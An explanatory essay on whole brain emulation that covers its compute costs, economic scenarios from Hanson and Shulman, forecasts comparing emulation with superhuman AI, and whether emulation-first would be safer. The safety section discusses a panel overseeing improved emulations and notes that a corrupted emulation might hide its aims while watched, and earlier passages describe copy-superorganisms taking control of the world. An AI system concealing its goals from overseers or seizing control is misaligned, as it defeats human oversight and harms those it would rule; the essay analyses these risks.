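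The researchers compared the simulation with a living brain. They adjusted its settings until its activity resembled functional MRI scans of a person looking at pictures, reaching a correlation of 0.75 across the cortex. When they trained it to predict how people would rate the emotional content of pictures, its predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.66. These are respectable results for a statistical model of brain scans. But the researchers had tuned the simulation to match such scans, and a functional MRI signal averages over huge numbers of neurons, so a simulation with very different wiring could have done as well.

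In 2021 a Japanese team simulated 68 billion neurons of the cerebellum, which helps coordinate movement, at 1/578 of real-time speed. *CerebroSim* (2026) describes a whole-brain simulator that runs at the scale of 100 trillion synapses, about twice as many as the Fudan model, on a supercomputer called LineShine. This brings the hardware closer to what a human emulation would need, but nobody has a map of a human brain's synapses to load into the simulator.

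## Could brain emulations set off an intelligence explosion?

Suppose researchers emulate the brain of a skilled person before anyone builds superhuman AI. The emulation's owner could copy it, run it faster than a living brain, train it once and copy the result, or alter it and observe the effects. All of these would speed up research. But only altering it could produce a mind more intelligent than the person scanned, and in an intelligence explosion each generation has to build a more intelligent one.

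Copying an emulation adds a worker. Hanson guessed in IEEE Spectrum's *Economics Of The Singularity* (2008) that the first emulation might cost many billions of dollars, the first copy millions, and the millionth copy thousands or less. Copying would also make training cheap. If training one patent lawyer costs a million dollars, training a thousand human lawyers costs a billion, while the training for a thousand copies of one emulation still costs a million. Hanson expected owners to train a few emulations intensively and copy only the best.

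In *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), Carl Shulman described a way to avoid the work lost when people get tired, bored or distracted. An owner could save an emulation at its most alert, start a fresh copy for every short task, and delete the copy afterwards. Shulman thought this might multiply output severalfold on jobs that take less than an hour. He expected the gain to happen only once, because a fully rested mind can't be made more rested.

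In a passage quoted in *From HLAI to Superintelligence*, a reader's notes on *Superintelligence*, Bostrom calls an emulation on fast hardware the simplest example of "speed superintelligence". At 10,000 times human speed, it could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. On the 20,000 or so H100 chips that a detailed emulation would probably need, the limit is closer to five times human speed, so a four-year thesis would take about ten months and be no better than the one the original person would have written.

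Altering emulations could make them more intelligent. Shulman suggested teaching thousands or millions of copies by different methods and building the next generation from those that did best. Researchers could also change the emulation software to imitate the effects of drugs, surgery or different genes. He expected most such changes to leave the emulation impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help.

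This resembles breeding, in which each generation can improve without the breeder becoming smarter. Suppose each round of tests takes three months of an emulation's life, or 18 calendar days at five times human speed, and finds an alteration that makes the emulation 2% better at research. If the gains compounded, 35 rounds would double its ability in about 21 months. Progress would speed up only if the improved emulations finished later rounds sooner or found larger gains. Progress would stall if the easy alterations ran out first.

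### Hanson's economy of copies

Yudkowsky cites Hanson's work on emulations as an example of growth that is not an intelligence explosion. In Hanson's model, owners run emulations to turn computers into skilled workers, and the economy's doubling time falls to months. But Hanson doesn't model a worker more intelligent than any human, or ask whether such a worker could invent a still more intelligent one.

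Hanson described this future in *If Uploads Come First* (1994). He assumed that AI would be extremely hard to design, but that people would learn enough about small parts of the brain to copy a whole one by brute force.

He imagined an uploaded contract lawyer who doesn't mind whether more people like her exist. When somebody offers to pay for a copy, she agrees if she thinks its life would be worth living, which depends on whether its wages would cover its hardware and some minimum standard of living. The copy could borrow the price of its brain and repay it from its earnings. Suppose hardware costs $10 an hour and she wants $5 more to live on. While lawyers earn $200 an hour, making another copy is very profitable. Each copy pushes the wage down, and she keeps agreeing until it reaches $15.

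Even if most uploads refused to copy themselves, wages would still fall, because a few willing ones could fill a profession with their copies. Copies don't need to grow up or go to school, so their population could grow as fast as factories built computers for them. Hanson expected natural selection to become strong again, favoring capable uploads who would work for very little and who valued life even when it was hard or short. Lenders would speed this up by seeking out such uploads, since they would be the most likely to repay.

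Although individual copies would be poor, total wealth would rise. Ordinary people could no longer live on their wages, but those who owned shares or land could become much richer. Hanson therefore advised readers to spread their savings across many kinds of assets.

Hanson (2016) describes an economy of emulations in detail in *The Age of Em*. He expects almost all wages to fall to within a factor of four of the cost of the hardware once 1,000 people are competing as emulations and owners have found 1,000 useful "tweaks" to their minds. In his scenario, most pay goes to copies of the 1,000 most productive people. Most copies exist for a single short task. A typical emulation thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, and the economy doubles every few weeks. The era lasts a calendar year or two, which a typical emulation would experience as one or two thousand years.

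### Why the economy would grow so fast

Hanson thinks fast minds matter less to fast growth than factories that could make workers as quickly as they make machines. He counts the idea that fast minds are the main cause among several popular myths about growth.

A standard formula shows why this would matter. In rich countries, about two-thirds of income goes directly to wages. If K stands for machines and buildings and L for labor, this suggests

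output = K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Doubling both machines and workers doubles output, but doubling the machines alone raises it by only 26%. Today people can build more machines in factories, but new workers take some twenty years to grow up. In Hanson's economy, factories could produce both, so growth would depend on how quickly factories could reproduce themselves and everything they use. He also expected stronger competition, and in 2008 he pointed out that the cost of computing had long fallen faster than the economy grew. If workers were computers, the cost of a worker would fall at that rate too.

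Hanson estimates a doubling time of a few weeks partly from how long today's factories take to produce their own mass in goods, and partly from how much growth sped up in the past. The human population doubled about every 250,000 years while people hunted and gathered, and about every 900 years once they farmed. The industrial economy doubles about every 15 years. Growth therefore sped up about 250-fold with farming and 60-fold with industry. Another speedup of that size would cut the doubling time from 15 years to between three weeks and three months. Hanson wrote in 2008 that it would be between a week and a month, which is faster than his own ratios imply.

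Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for the size of a third. The economics website Econlib (2016) published a blunter objection, that monthly doubling is an extraordinary claim and Hanson lacks the extraordinary evidence it needs. The physical demands are a good reason to agree. Twelve monthly doublings would make the economy 4,096 times as large. Even if each unit of output needed 99% less energy, the economy would use about 41 times as much energy as it did a year earlier, and supplying it would require new power stations.

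The formula is still a good reason to expect faster growth if cheap emulations arrive. Doubling every two years instead of every fifteen would be a huge change for an economy, and it wouldn't require factories to reproduce themselves in a month.

### Why Hanson expects no runaway mind

Hanson's emulations can't redesign themselves, because in his scenario nobody understands the brain well enough. Owners might enlarge one region, shrink another, or weaken an emulation's interest in art or parenting, but larger changes would usually break something. He expects the economy to double many times before human-level AI software appears. Even then, he thinks it quite unlikely that one small project would outpace all the others and take over the world.

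Hanson compares the story of an intelligence explosion to a comic book plot about a super-villain in a secret laboratory. *Hanson on intelligence explosion, from Age of Em* (Muehlhauser, 2016) reproduces a passage in which he gives fifteen reasons to doubt it. Several amount to the claim that intelligence has no single master part to improve. He thinks a brain is more like a city, which works well because of many good details rather than one brilliant plan. Other reasons are that better algorithms have tended to follow better hardware and that most research progress doesn't come from a few geniuses.

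Hanson lists these reasons quickly, and Muehlhauser agreed with a reader who complained that the works Hanson cites are much weaker than his statements. Events since 2016 support Hanson on one point. The transformer, the network design behind today's leading language models, was an advance in architecture when it appeared in 2017, but many companies soon used it and no single team used it to pull far ahead. However, Hanson's argument is about one project outpacing everyone else. It doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion spread across an industry, with many companies copying each other's improvements.

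Emulations might also start an explosion by building AI. In *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*, a talk based on joint work with Shulman, Anna Salamon argued that emulation is not a stable endpoint. Hanson agrees that the era of uploads would end, either with human-level AI or when people learned to modify brains substantially. Their views are closer than they sound, because Hanson measures the era's length in economic doublings or in the experience of very fast minds. If the economy doubled every month, twenty doublings would take 20 months. In either account, AI would arrive soon after emulation for anyone living at human speed.

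### Copies that act as one

Shulman thought competition would favor what he called superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members would sacrifice themselves for the group's aims. An owner who constantly restarts fresh copies also constantly deletes old ones. A copy that cared mainly about its own survival would try to escape, but one that regarded the others as itself, or cared more about their shared project, might accept deletion.

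Some people already hold suitable views. Shulman cites a 2009 survey that asked philosophers about a machine that destroys your body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned toward the view that you survive. Someone who thinks this way might consider losing a copy made that morning no worse than forgetting a drunken evening.

With wages close to the cost of hardware, a group with even a modest advantage could outbid its rivals for computers. Shulman also described how such a group could pay for research on better minds. If a company improved an emulation and the improved version copied itself freely, wages would fall and the company would recover little of what it had spent. A superorganism could limit its numbers, keep its profits and spend them on the next round of experiments. To keep its members' aims from drifting apart, it could delete each copy after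 a short time and replace it with a new one made from the same saved state.

Shulman applied the idea to war. Suppose one country could destroy another with a first strike but would lose 90% of its own population in the retaliation. That would deter a country of separate individuals, but a superorganism could soon replace its members on captured hardware, so the loss might be no worse for it than an ordinary day's deletions. He thought such groups could therefore end up controlling the world, through conquest or through treaties enforced by teams of copies from every side.

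Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs* that shared values are common in small groups and rare in large ones, in nature and in human organizations. He thought contracts and property rights would bring most of the same benefits more cheaply. For example, a copy could agree before its creation that its life would end when it could no longer pay for its hardware. He accepted that copies of one highly trained worker would find it somewhat easier to cooperate, but saw no reason to expect the same of a whole civilization.

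History is a weak guide here, because no society has had a million members with identical memories. Hanson's other objection is stronger. Copies that do different jobs learn different things, and there may be no way to merge what they have learned into one mind. A group that stays loyal by repeatedly resetting its members to the same saved state loses most of their experience. It could pass on written results, but it would lose the skill behind them unless it chose one experienced copy as the new template and gave up the others. This would slow the experiments that Shulman hoped the group would support.

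### Bostrom's path to superintelligence

Bostrom treats emulation as one of several paths to superintelligence, along with AI, biological improvement of the brain, brain-computer links and better organizations. According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, a summary of that part of his book, he thought scanning, image processing and computing could make emulation possible by very roughly the middle of this century. Shulman reports that Bostrom had also described an emulation that finds ways to enhance its own intelligence, uses that added intelligence to find more, and imposes bad values on the future. Such repeated self-enhancement would be an intelligence explosion in the strict sense, and it requires the kind of redesign that Hanson rules out.

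A commenter on the reading group's summary suggests that emulation could arrive abruptly because it would in effect copy a finished design from nature, whereas most technology improves in small steps. The commenter compares it to picking the lock on a store of advanced machines, where better tools bring nothing until the door opens and everything inside becomes available at once.

Whether the change is abrupt depends on which technology is ready last. Hanson notes that if it is computers, the change will be gradual and people will see it coming, because the first emulations will be too expensive to copy widely. If it is a good model of how brain cells work, computers will already be cheap, and the change could be sudden and unexpected.

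### How many emulations could the world run?

If scanning and modeling were ready today, brain emulation would still lack the computers it needs. The *AI 2027* scenario implies that the world will have computing power equal to 100 million H100s by the end of 2027. If each emulation needs 20,000 H100-equivalents, all of that computing power could run 5,000 emulations, and one percent of it could run 50.

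If fresh copies let those 50 work all 168 hours of the week at five times human speed, they would match about 1,000 people working 40 hours. But renting their chips at $2 an hour each would cost about $17.5 billion a year, enough to pay each of those 1,000 people $17 million.

The contract lawyer would also have no reason to copy herself. An emulation costs $40,000 an hour to run, or $8,000 for each hour of its own experience if it runs five times as fast as a human. A human professional who charges $200 an hour costs one-fortieth as much. The cost of running an emulation would have to halve more than five times before Hanson's spiral of copying and falling wages could begin even in well-paid work.

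His typical emulation, which thinks a thousand times as fast as a human, is further off because signals take too long to travel between so many chips. A brain could run at that speed only if it fitted on far fewer chips or needed far fewer steps.

A million emulations could run on 1% of the 2027 stock only if the compute each one needs fell 20,000-fold, which is about 14 halvings. Each emulation would then use the equivalent of one H100, at $2 an hour. If Hanson is right about wages, it would earn between $2 and $8 an hour.

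Better software alone can't save that much while the emulation keeps its wiring. The wiring diagram alone would fill the memory of about 25,000 H100s. Several smaller savings are possible:

- **Deleting weak synapses** might reduce the requirement from 20,000 chips to 10,000, which is one halving, if this untested step works.
- **Specialized chips** could have more memory and less arithmetic, since an emulation running at human speed needs the memory of 20,000 H100s but the arithmetic of only about 5,000. If this saved a factor of four, it would supply two more halvings.
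- **Cheaper computing in general** would have to supply the other 11. At one halving every two years, that would take 22 years.

Buying more computers would also help, but not enough. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so one emulation would need 14 megawatts for its chips, while a living brain runs on about 20 watts. A million emulations would use roughly four times as much electricity as the world generates now.

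The largest saving in computing power would come from reproducing what the brain does without simulating its wiring. Engineers could train a smaller artificial network to imitate the emulation, a method called distillation. If Carlsmith's low estimate of the brain's computing power, 10^15 operations a second, is right, a single H100 chip might be fast enough. Hanson assumed the same figure in 1994, with 125 terabytes of memory.

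Copying an emulation's next few seconds of behavior might be fairly easy, but copying how its beliefs, skills and memories develop over a year is much harder, because engineers would probably need examples that span whole years. Each year of emulated life would cost about $350 million at human speed, or $70 million at five times that speed. The result might also be only a simulation of the person rather than an emulation.

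High costs would also hold back attempts to make emulations more intelligent. Testing 1,000 alterations, each on one copy for a month of its life, would cost about $6 billion at first. After a 20,000-fold fall in price, the same tests would cost about $1.5 million, even at human speed, and thousands of laboratories could try them. Emulations are therefore unlikely to start an intelligence explosion by experimenting on themselves until long after the first one runs, unless scanning and modeling take so long that computers are already cheap when it does.

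### Would AI still be cheaper?

Cheaper chips would not help emulations catch up with AI, because AI runs on the same chips and its cost would fall by the same proportion. The 20,000 H100s that one emulation needs could run 1,250 to 2,500 copies of a leading AI model, at 8 to 16 chips each. Only savings specific to emulation, such as deleting synapses or distillation, would narrow the gap.

At $10 to $30 per million tokens, a leading model can write a 2,000-word memo for between 3 and 9 cents. An emulation that took three hours to write it at human speed would cost $120,000. If the emulation's costs then fell 20,000-fold while the price of AI stayed the same, its memo would cost $6, still at least 60 times as much as the model's.

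This comparison assumes that the AI's memo is as good. Where AI can't yet do a job, an emulation competes with human professionals instead, and employers would readily pay $2 an hour for one. The economic case for emulation is therefore strongest if AI stalls below the human level for decades while computers keep getting cheaper, which is roughly what Hanson assumed in 1994. If AI can do research as well as an emulated scientist, companies that want more research will buy AI because it costs far less, and emulations will add little to an intelligence explosion.

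## Which will come first, superhuman AI or human brain emulation?

Superhuman AI will very probably come first. Most recent forecasts put it within a few years, while the most careful recent estimate puts a human brain emulation about two decades away.

The AI Futures Project forecasts two milestones. The first is a superhuman AI researcher, meaning AI so good that a company would rather have it and no human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI. The second is AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks. On November 10, 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predicted that the first would probably arrive in 2027 unless people deliberately slowed development. Their estimates of the chance of the second arriving before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

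The forecasting group Sentinel moved its date for superhuman AI from 2031 to about 2028, according to Croxton's *‘I was seriously wrong’* (2026). Two founders of Google DeepMind have given dates for human-level AI, which is a lower threshold. The Free Press Journal reported in October 2026 that Demis Hassabis expected it within two to three years. In November, Digg reported that Shane Legg gave a provisional 65% chance of a "minimal" version before 2028, roughly an AI that can do the mental tasks most people can. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (February 2026) gives a slower forecast.

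The main forecasts for emulation are in Sandberg and Bostrom's 2008 roadmap and Schons's 2026 essay. Kurzweil gave dates for both emulation and superhuman AI in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, which put the singularity in 2045.

| Who and when | What they predict | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Human-level AI | 2029 |
| METR, February 2026 | AI does 99% of AI research | About 2032 |
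| Hassabis, October 2026 | Human-level AI | 2028–2029 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Sentinel, November 2026 | Superhuman AI | About 2028 |
| Legg, November 2026 | "Minimal" human-level AI | 65% chance before 2028 |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | Mind uploading | End of the 2030s |
| Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008 | Human emulation, if modeling neurons' electrical behavior is enough | Before mid-century |
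| Schons, 2026 | First human emulation, not of a particular person | Late 2040s, or 20 to 50 years later |

### How firm are the AI dates?

The forecast by Lifland and colleagues depends heavily on METR's finding that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. The finding surprised them because, less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress that much by November.

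They then estimated when a superhuman AI researcher would arrive. When they kept only the runs of their full model that matched METR's figure, the middle date was February 2027. Extending the recent pace of progress in a straight line gave the second half of 2027, and extending the trend in how much researchers say AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. These dates are close together, but most of the methods use Anthropic's figures from the same few months, so the estimates are not independent. If Anthropic's recent pace turns out to be a one-time gain, most of the dates will move later.

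Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, makes a different objection. He had largely endorsed METR's findings in an earlier post, but he points out that they only concern AI's ability to do AI research. People who expect superintelligence to take longer usually accept that AI will become good at this. They doubt that superintelligence will soon follow, because AI may need data from other fields that it can't generate inside a computer. For example, an AI could run thousands of training experiments in a week and still have no new evidence about which patients recover. METR's report doesn't address this doubt, so it gives these people little reason to change their minds.

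Tadepalli also doubts that AI helps researchers as much as some of them think. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff reported speed-ups of up to 12 times. By his calculation, even a sevenfold speed-up would mean that Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its best AI. OpenAI asked its researchers how much of their team's staff they would give up to keep the newest AI instead of going back to an older model, GPT-5.2. The typical answer was 40%, which he converts to a speed-up of about 1.3. That figure is probably too low, because the comparison was not with having no AI at all, but it is still a good reason to distrust the highest reports.

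Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50%. He would be surprised, though not shocked, if nobody had tried to slow down and there was still nothing close to one by the end of 2028. He therefore disagrees with Lifland and colleagues by about a year or two, which does not affect whether AI or emulation comes first.

The AI Futures Project forecasts when there will be an "automated coder", meaning AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers. In a February note, METR criticized the model behind these forecasts for being too sensitive to one poorly known number, which describes how quickly longer tasks get easier for AI to master. Changing that number could move the forecast from 2028 to 2049. Daniel Kokotajlo's median date also moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in about three months,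 according to the project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026).

Recent forecasts have mostly erred in the other direction, by underestimating AI progress. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Professional forecasters predicted much slower progress than occurred, and AI experts somewhat slower. Only the leaders of AI companies were too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months. If the same correction applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, human-level AI would arrive between late 2028 and late 2035. Todd's correction is based on much shorter forecasts, but even the later date is more than ten years before Schons expects a human emulation.

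### Emulation without superhuman AI

Schons's date depends on the success of several earlier projects. Researchers would first have to emulate an insect or a fish larva accurately. A convincing mouse emulation would follow in the 2030s, and a human one by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. He calls these dates optimistic and says the mouse emulation could easily take ten years longer. If the human emulation took 20 to 50 years longer, it would arrive between the late 2060s and the late 2090s.

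Existing research plans are no faster. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health began a project to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and, by 2033, to have in place what is needed to produce a complete mouse wiring diagram. Nearly every AI date in the table comes before 2033. After that, researchers would still have to turn a mouse map into a working emulation, then repeat the process with the human brain, which is more than a thousand times as large.

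If modeling neurons' electrical behavior was enough, Sandberg and Bostrom expected human brain emulation before the middle of the century and emulation of small mammals' brains one or two decades earlier. In 2014 Sandberg replaced the single date with a Monte Carlo model. The model picks a random value for each unknown, such as how much detail an emulation needs, how fast computers improve and how long the neuroscience takes, then calculates when an emulation would become possible. Repeating this many times with new values produces a wide spread of dates. The spread shows how uncertain the forecast is, but any errors in the ranges Sandberg chose for the unknowns carry over into the results.

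Schons's forecast of the late 2040s is close to the date the roadmap gave 18 years earlier. Forecasts of human emulation have stayed roughly the same, while many forecasts of superhuman AI have moved closer. Kurzweil's date for uploading, the end of the 2030s, relied on tiny robots scanning the brain from inside its blood vessels. That date now looks too early unless AI speeds up the work.

### How soon would emulation follow AI?

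Schons's date doesn't count on help from superintelligence. Suppose a superintelligent AI already existed, and somebody gave it about $10 billion and asked for a human emulation as soon as possible. It would have to complete three main stages:

- **Learning the rules that neurons follow (3 to 12 months).** Neurons grown in a laboratory take one to three months to mature. In the best case, the AI would need only two batches, one to work out the rules and another to check them. If computer simulations couldn't replace most of the experiments, it would need three or four.
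- **Testing on mice (2 to 4 months).** The AI would scan at least one mouse brain, emulate it, and compare its behavior with a real mouse's. Each correction would add weeks or months.
- **Scanning a human brain (2 to 4 months).** This includes preparing the tissue, imaging it and reconstructing the wiring, with a huge number of microscopes working at once.

The stages take 7 to 20 months in total. If they overlapped a little and everything worked the first time, the total might fall to about six months, but more than a year is more likely.

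The stages can't overlap much. The AI would learn little from a mouse emulation until it had at least a first version of the rules. Scanning a person before the mouse emulation worked would be reckless, because the AI could not repeat the scan if it had failed to label an important protein. A cautious developer might also test the method on a monkey first, adding another stage.

Checking that an emulation stays sane over the long term would also take time, because even at five times human speed, a year of its life would take about ten weeks.

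These estimates also assume that somebody wants an emulation urgently. By then AI would do most work far more cheaply, so a company might see no reason to spend $10 billion on one. Governments might also forbid a procedure that kills the person scanned.

### Which steps AI could speed up

AI would help most with tracing neurons and checking the results. Existing software could make a first tracing of the whole brain for under a million dollars in chip time, and an AI that recognized neurons as well as an expert could take over the 300 billion hours of checking. It could also design better experiments and write better models.

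The chemistry is harder to speed up. The human brain would have to be cut into about 1.2 million blocks of one cubic millimeter each. In expansion microscopy, each block needs around 12 hours to set in a gel, four hours of chemical treatment, two hours to swell, another 12 hours in a second gel, and four hours for each round of labels. With one round of labels, that comes to 34 hours before any imaging. Laboratories can treat many blocks at once, but even with unlimited equipment, preparing a whole brain would probably take several weeks.

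The microscopes may be the biggest problem for the six-month schedule. Even with the faster light microscopy that engineers hope to develop, imaging would take 16,000 machine-years. Finishing in four months would require 48,000 microscopes, and finishing in two would require 96,000. Factories currently make a few hundred comparable research microscopes a year. The parts for 96,000 might cost $5 billion to $10 billion.

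The schedule is realistic only if factories produce these microscopes during the 5 to 16 months when the neurons grow and the mice are tested. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* that new high-tech factories usually take one to three years to build, and that even Tesla's Shanghai factory, which was built exceptionally fast, took ten months. Existing makers of cameras and lasers could switch to microscope parts sooner. Still, making tens of thousands of complex instruments within five months of deciding to build them seems very unlikely, so emulation within six months also seems very unlikely.

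A superintelligence might find a better way to scan, perhaps one that no human has considered. One existing alternative uses intense X-rays to image preserved brain tissue without slicing it, at a resolution better than 40 nanometers. So far it has worked only on samples tens of micrometers across, and scanning a human brain at current speeds would take millions of years. Another method uses viruses to give each neuron a genetic barcode, so that DNA sequencing can show which neurons connect. That would mean infecting all 86 billion neurons in a living brain, and the result wouldn't record the shape of the neurons or the chemistry of their synapses. Neither method is close to replacing the microscopes.

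AI might save more time on the plasticity rules, by simulating neurons instead of growing them. A simulation shows every molecule at every moment, while a real experiment destroys the cell and shows only its final state. But simulating one measurement of how a synapse changes would now cost roughly $20,000 to $2 million, compared with $30 to $100 for a real measurement. An AI can't do much to make a neuron mature faster, but it might find a way to cut the cost of simulation by a factor of thousands. Checking the simulations would still require at least one batch of real neurons.

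### Would fast AI mean fast brain science?

Schons concluded that AI probably didn't make his dates too cautious. He expects AI to speed up parts of the work enormously, but he doubts that the gains will multiply through a process with dozens of interdependent steps. Much of the necessary skill also comes from years of hands-on laboratory work.

If the process has thirty steps and each has a 95% chance of working the first time, the chance that all thirty do is about one in five. When a step fails, somebody has to prepare new tissue or grow new cells, even if an AI finds the cause quickly. This is a strong objection to the shortest schedule, which allows almost no time for failures.

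MacAskill and Moorhouse, of the research group Forethought, expect a much greater acceleration. They argue that AI able to replace human researchers would probably compress decades of scientific and technological development into years or months. In their model, fitting a century of progress into ten years requires research effort to grow about 600-fold by the end of the decade. Even in their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-million-fold in the decade after it matches human research effort.

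They know that thought can't replace every experiment, and give three main reasons to expect very rapid progress anyway:

- Fields that need few experiments, such as mathematics, could raise the average even if others lagged behind.
- AI researchers could spend the equivalent of millions of years of human thought on designing each experiment and analyzing the results.
- AI could master many fields at once and combine ideas from them.

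The first reason doesn't help emulation, because a century of progress in mathematics would not make neurons grow faster. The other two do help, since well-chosen experiments could reduce the number of batches and failed scans. But emulating a brain is much more like developing a drug than proving a theorem, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* concedes that progress would be less explosive where experiments are slow or expensive, as in drug development.

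Much depends on how they combine thinking with physical work. In one version of their model, thinking accounts for 70% of research and physical labor and equipment for 30%:

research effort = thinking^0.7 × physical resources^0.3

Under one formula, a thousandfold increase in thinking alone raises research effort about 126-fold, and enough thinking can make up for any shortage of equipment. In another version, progress is increasingly limited by experiments that have to be run one after another. Ten million times as much research effort then makes technology advance only about 13 times as fast, and MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that this makes their case much less clear.

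Even so, at 13 times the normal pace, the roughly 22 years of work left before Schons's date would take about 20 months. This comparison is rough, because the model describes technology as a whole and brain science could easily be slower.

The delay between superintelligence and emulation depends on how much of those 22 years is work that nobody can speed up. If the share is a twentieth, emulation could follow in a little over a year, and if it is a third, in about seven years. Nobody has measured the share, but a third seems high because much of today's work consists of raising money, training people and checking images. A delay of one to several years is therefore more plausible than either six months or Schons's two decades.

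The date of human emulation then depends mostly on the date of superintelligence. If superintelligence arrived at the start of 2028, the first human emulation could follow between 2029 and the mid-2030s, provided that people wanted one and could still decide such things. It would probably come within the lifetimes of many people alive today, but too late to affect how the first superintelligence was built.

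### What could reverse the order?

A long halt to AI development could let emulation come first. Lifland and colleagues want AI companies to pause or slow down together, followed by an international agreement. Mowshowitz notes that a pause would push his forecasts later. A pause of a year or two would make little difference to which comes first, because a halt starting in 2027 would have to last about 20 years to reach Schons's date for emulation, or 40 to 70 years if emulation is delayed as much as he thinks it might be.

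Few such agreements would be likely to last. A halt with a 5% chance of collapsing each year would have about a 36% chance of lasting 20 years. If the yearly chance of collapse were 10%, the chance of lasting that long would be about 12%. Researchers could shorten the wait by continuing to use the AI that already existed to help trace neurons and analyze recordings.

AI could also stall without a ban. The step from AI research to everything else, which Tadepalli doubts, might take decades, or an automated coder might arrive closer to 2049 than to 2028. Emulation would then have a real chance of coming first, if it avoided the delays that Schons warns about. AI's recent progress makes such a long stall unlikely.

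A surge in funding could bring emulation much closer, because the field is tiny. Fewer than 500 people work specifically on brain emulation, on perhaps a few tens of millions of dollars a year. Companies spend hundreds of billions a year on AI, so even the tens of billions that Schons estimates for a first human emulation would be a small part of one year's AI spending. Money on that scale could pay for microscopes and for testing several methods at once.

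But a field of 500 people can't spend billions well straight away. It would have to spend years training scientists and building laboratories, and then emulate the brains of an insect, a mouse and a human in turn. Extra money might bring human emulation forward from the late 2040s to the 2030s, but hardly to 2028. Money spent now also wouldn't do much to shorten the wait for emulation after superintelligence arrives, because AI would soon be able to redo most of the work. Even a finished map of a mouse brain would help only if it included the right molecules. Funding is therefore most likely to change which comes first if AI is also halted or delayed.

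A later halt could be much shorter. If governments stopped AI development once AI could do most scientific work but before it became superintelligent, that AI could help build an emulation within perhaps a few years. Human-level AI would still have come first, but emulation would arrive before superintelligence. Such a halt would be hard to maintain, because companies would already have AI capable of building its successors and would have to refrain from using it to do so.

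## Would it be safer if brain emulation came first?

Nobody knows how to ensure that a superhuman AI would share its makers' goals. A brain emulation would at least start with human motives. Some AI safety researchers have therefore hoped that emulation would come first, and that emulations would then help build superintelligence safely. That hope has faded as AI has progressed faster than emulation, and it was never clear that emulation would be the safer technology.

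### Why start with a person?

Salamon described emulations as "a relatively known quantity" compared with AIs. People have long experience of human abilities, desires and misbehavior, so they could prepare laws and safeguards before anyone ran an emulation. They would also have plenty of warning. Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) points out that emulation requires years of laborious work on scanning and modeling, while a breakthrough in AI could come from one unexpected idea.

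If brain emulation came first, the emulations could do AI safety research at high speed. Salamon gave the example of the atomic bomb, which the United States had four years before any other country. A country with the same lead in emulation, running emulations a thousand times as fast as humans, would have 4,000 years of thinking time. Bostrom imagined a six-month lead at 100,000 times human speed, or 50,000 years. But a detailed emulation could probably run at no more than five times human speed, and then the four-year lead would give only 20 years of thinking time and the six-month lead two and a half.

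Salamon thought the world's chances were "probably better" with emulation first, but wasn't sure that anyone could make it come first. According to the *AGI Safety Literature Review*, Daniel Eth went further in 2017, arguing that emulation was likely the best path to safe human-level AI, especially if researchers copied unusually moral people. The idea still had supporters in May 2024, when 60 experts met in Berkeley to discuss how emulation and brain-computer links might help align AI. Foresight Institute's *Advancing safe AI neurotech BCI and WBE for AI alignment* lists Sandberg as one of the two chairs. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) reports that another gathering rated emulation as potentially the most useful contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but the least feasible.

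Eon Systems, the startup behind the virtual fly, presents uploading as a human route to superintelligence. Andregg contrasts it with a future in which a few laboratories build "opaque AI systems" and everyone else hopes for the best. He says an upload could run fast enough to keep up with AI and still have the person's own values and moral intuitions.

Schons began studying emulation for similar reasons. He thought AI models might act more in line with human values if researchers could put thought and behavior from human brains directly into them. He is now "less certain" of this, given how fast AI is developing. He gives more weight to other uses, such as running some mental health experiments on a model brain before a living one.

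### Would the copy stay trustworthy?

A copy might do useful work without having the original person's motives. Bostrom thought capturing a person's motives might require a very accurate emulation. Even a perfect copy of a kind person might change after becoming far more intelligent and getting a chance to take over the world. Vinge had the same worry about amplified humans, who would keep the instincts of a species that evolved to fight.

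Bostrom suggested a way to make emulations more intelligent without corrupting them. Researchers would try each improvement on a few emulations, and a panel of unimproved ones would study the results. The rest would get the improvement only if the panel approved. If the change had made the first few dangerous, the others would outnumber them and could shut them out of important decisions.

This supervision would not take much computing power. If there were one overseer for every two workers, one senior overseer for every two overseers, and so on, the total number of overseers would be 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … times the number of workers. That sum never exceeds 1, so supervision would at most double the computing power needed.

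It would take a long time, though. If each improvement added 2% to an emulation's ability and the panel observed the results for a year of emulated life, doubling the ability would take about seven years, even at five times human speed. A rival in a hurry would skip the wait. The panel might also miss something, because it could try out its tests only on minds like its own before using them on cleverer ones. A corrupted emulation might hide its aims for as long as the panel watched.

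### What if researchers copy only part of a brain?

Long before anyone can emulate a whole brain, researchers may understand parts of it well enough to use them in AI. Bostrom calls the result neuromorphic AI, and he expects it to be less safe on average than AI that engineers design from scratch. Its makers could copy features of the brain without knowing why they work, and copying them would not give the AI human motives.

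*A case that whole brain emulation research is net-harmful by default*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that solving anywhere between 5% and 95% of the problems in brain emulation would do harm. Its main reason for avoiding the research is that AI companies could use the partial results before anyone could build an emulation that thought and cared like a person. It says that even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron might help them.

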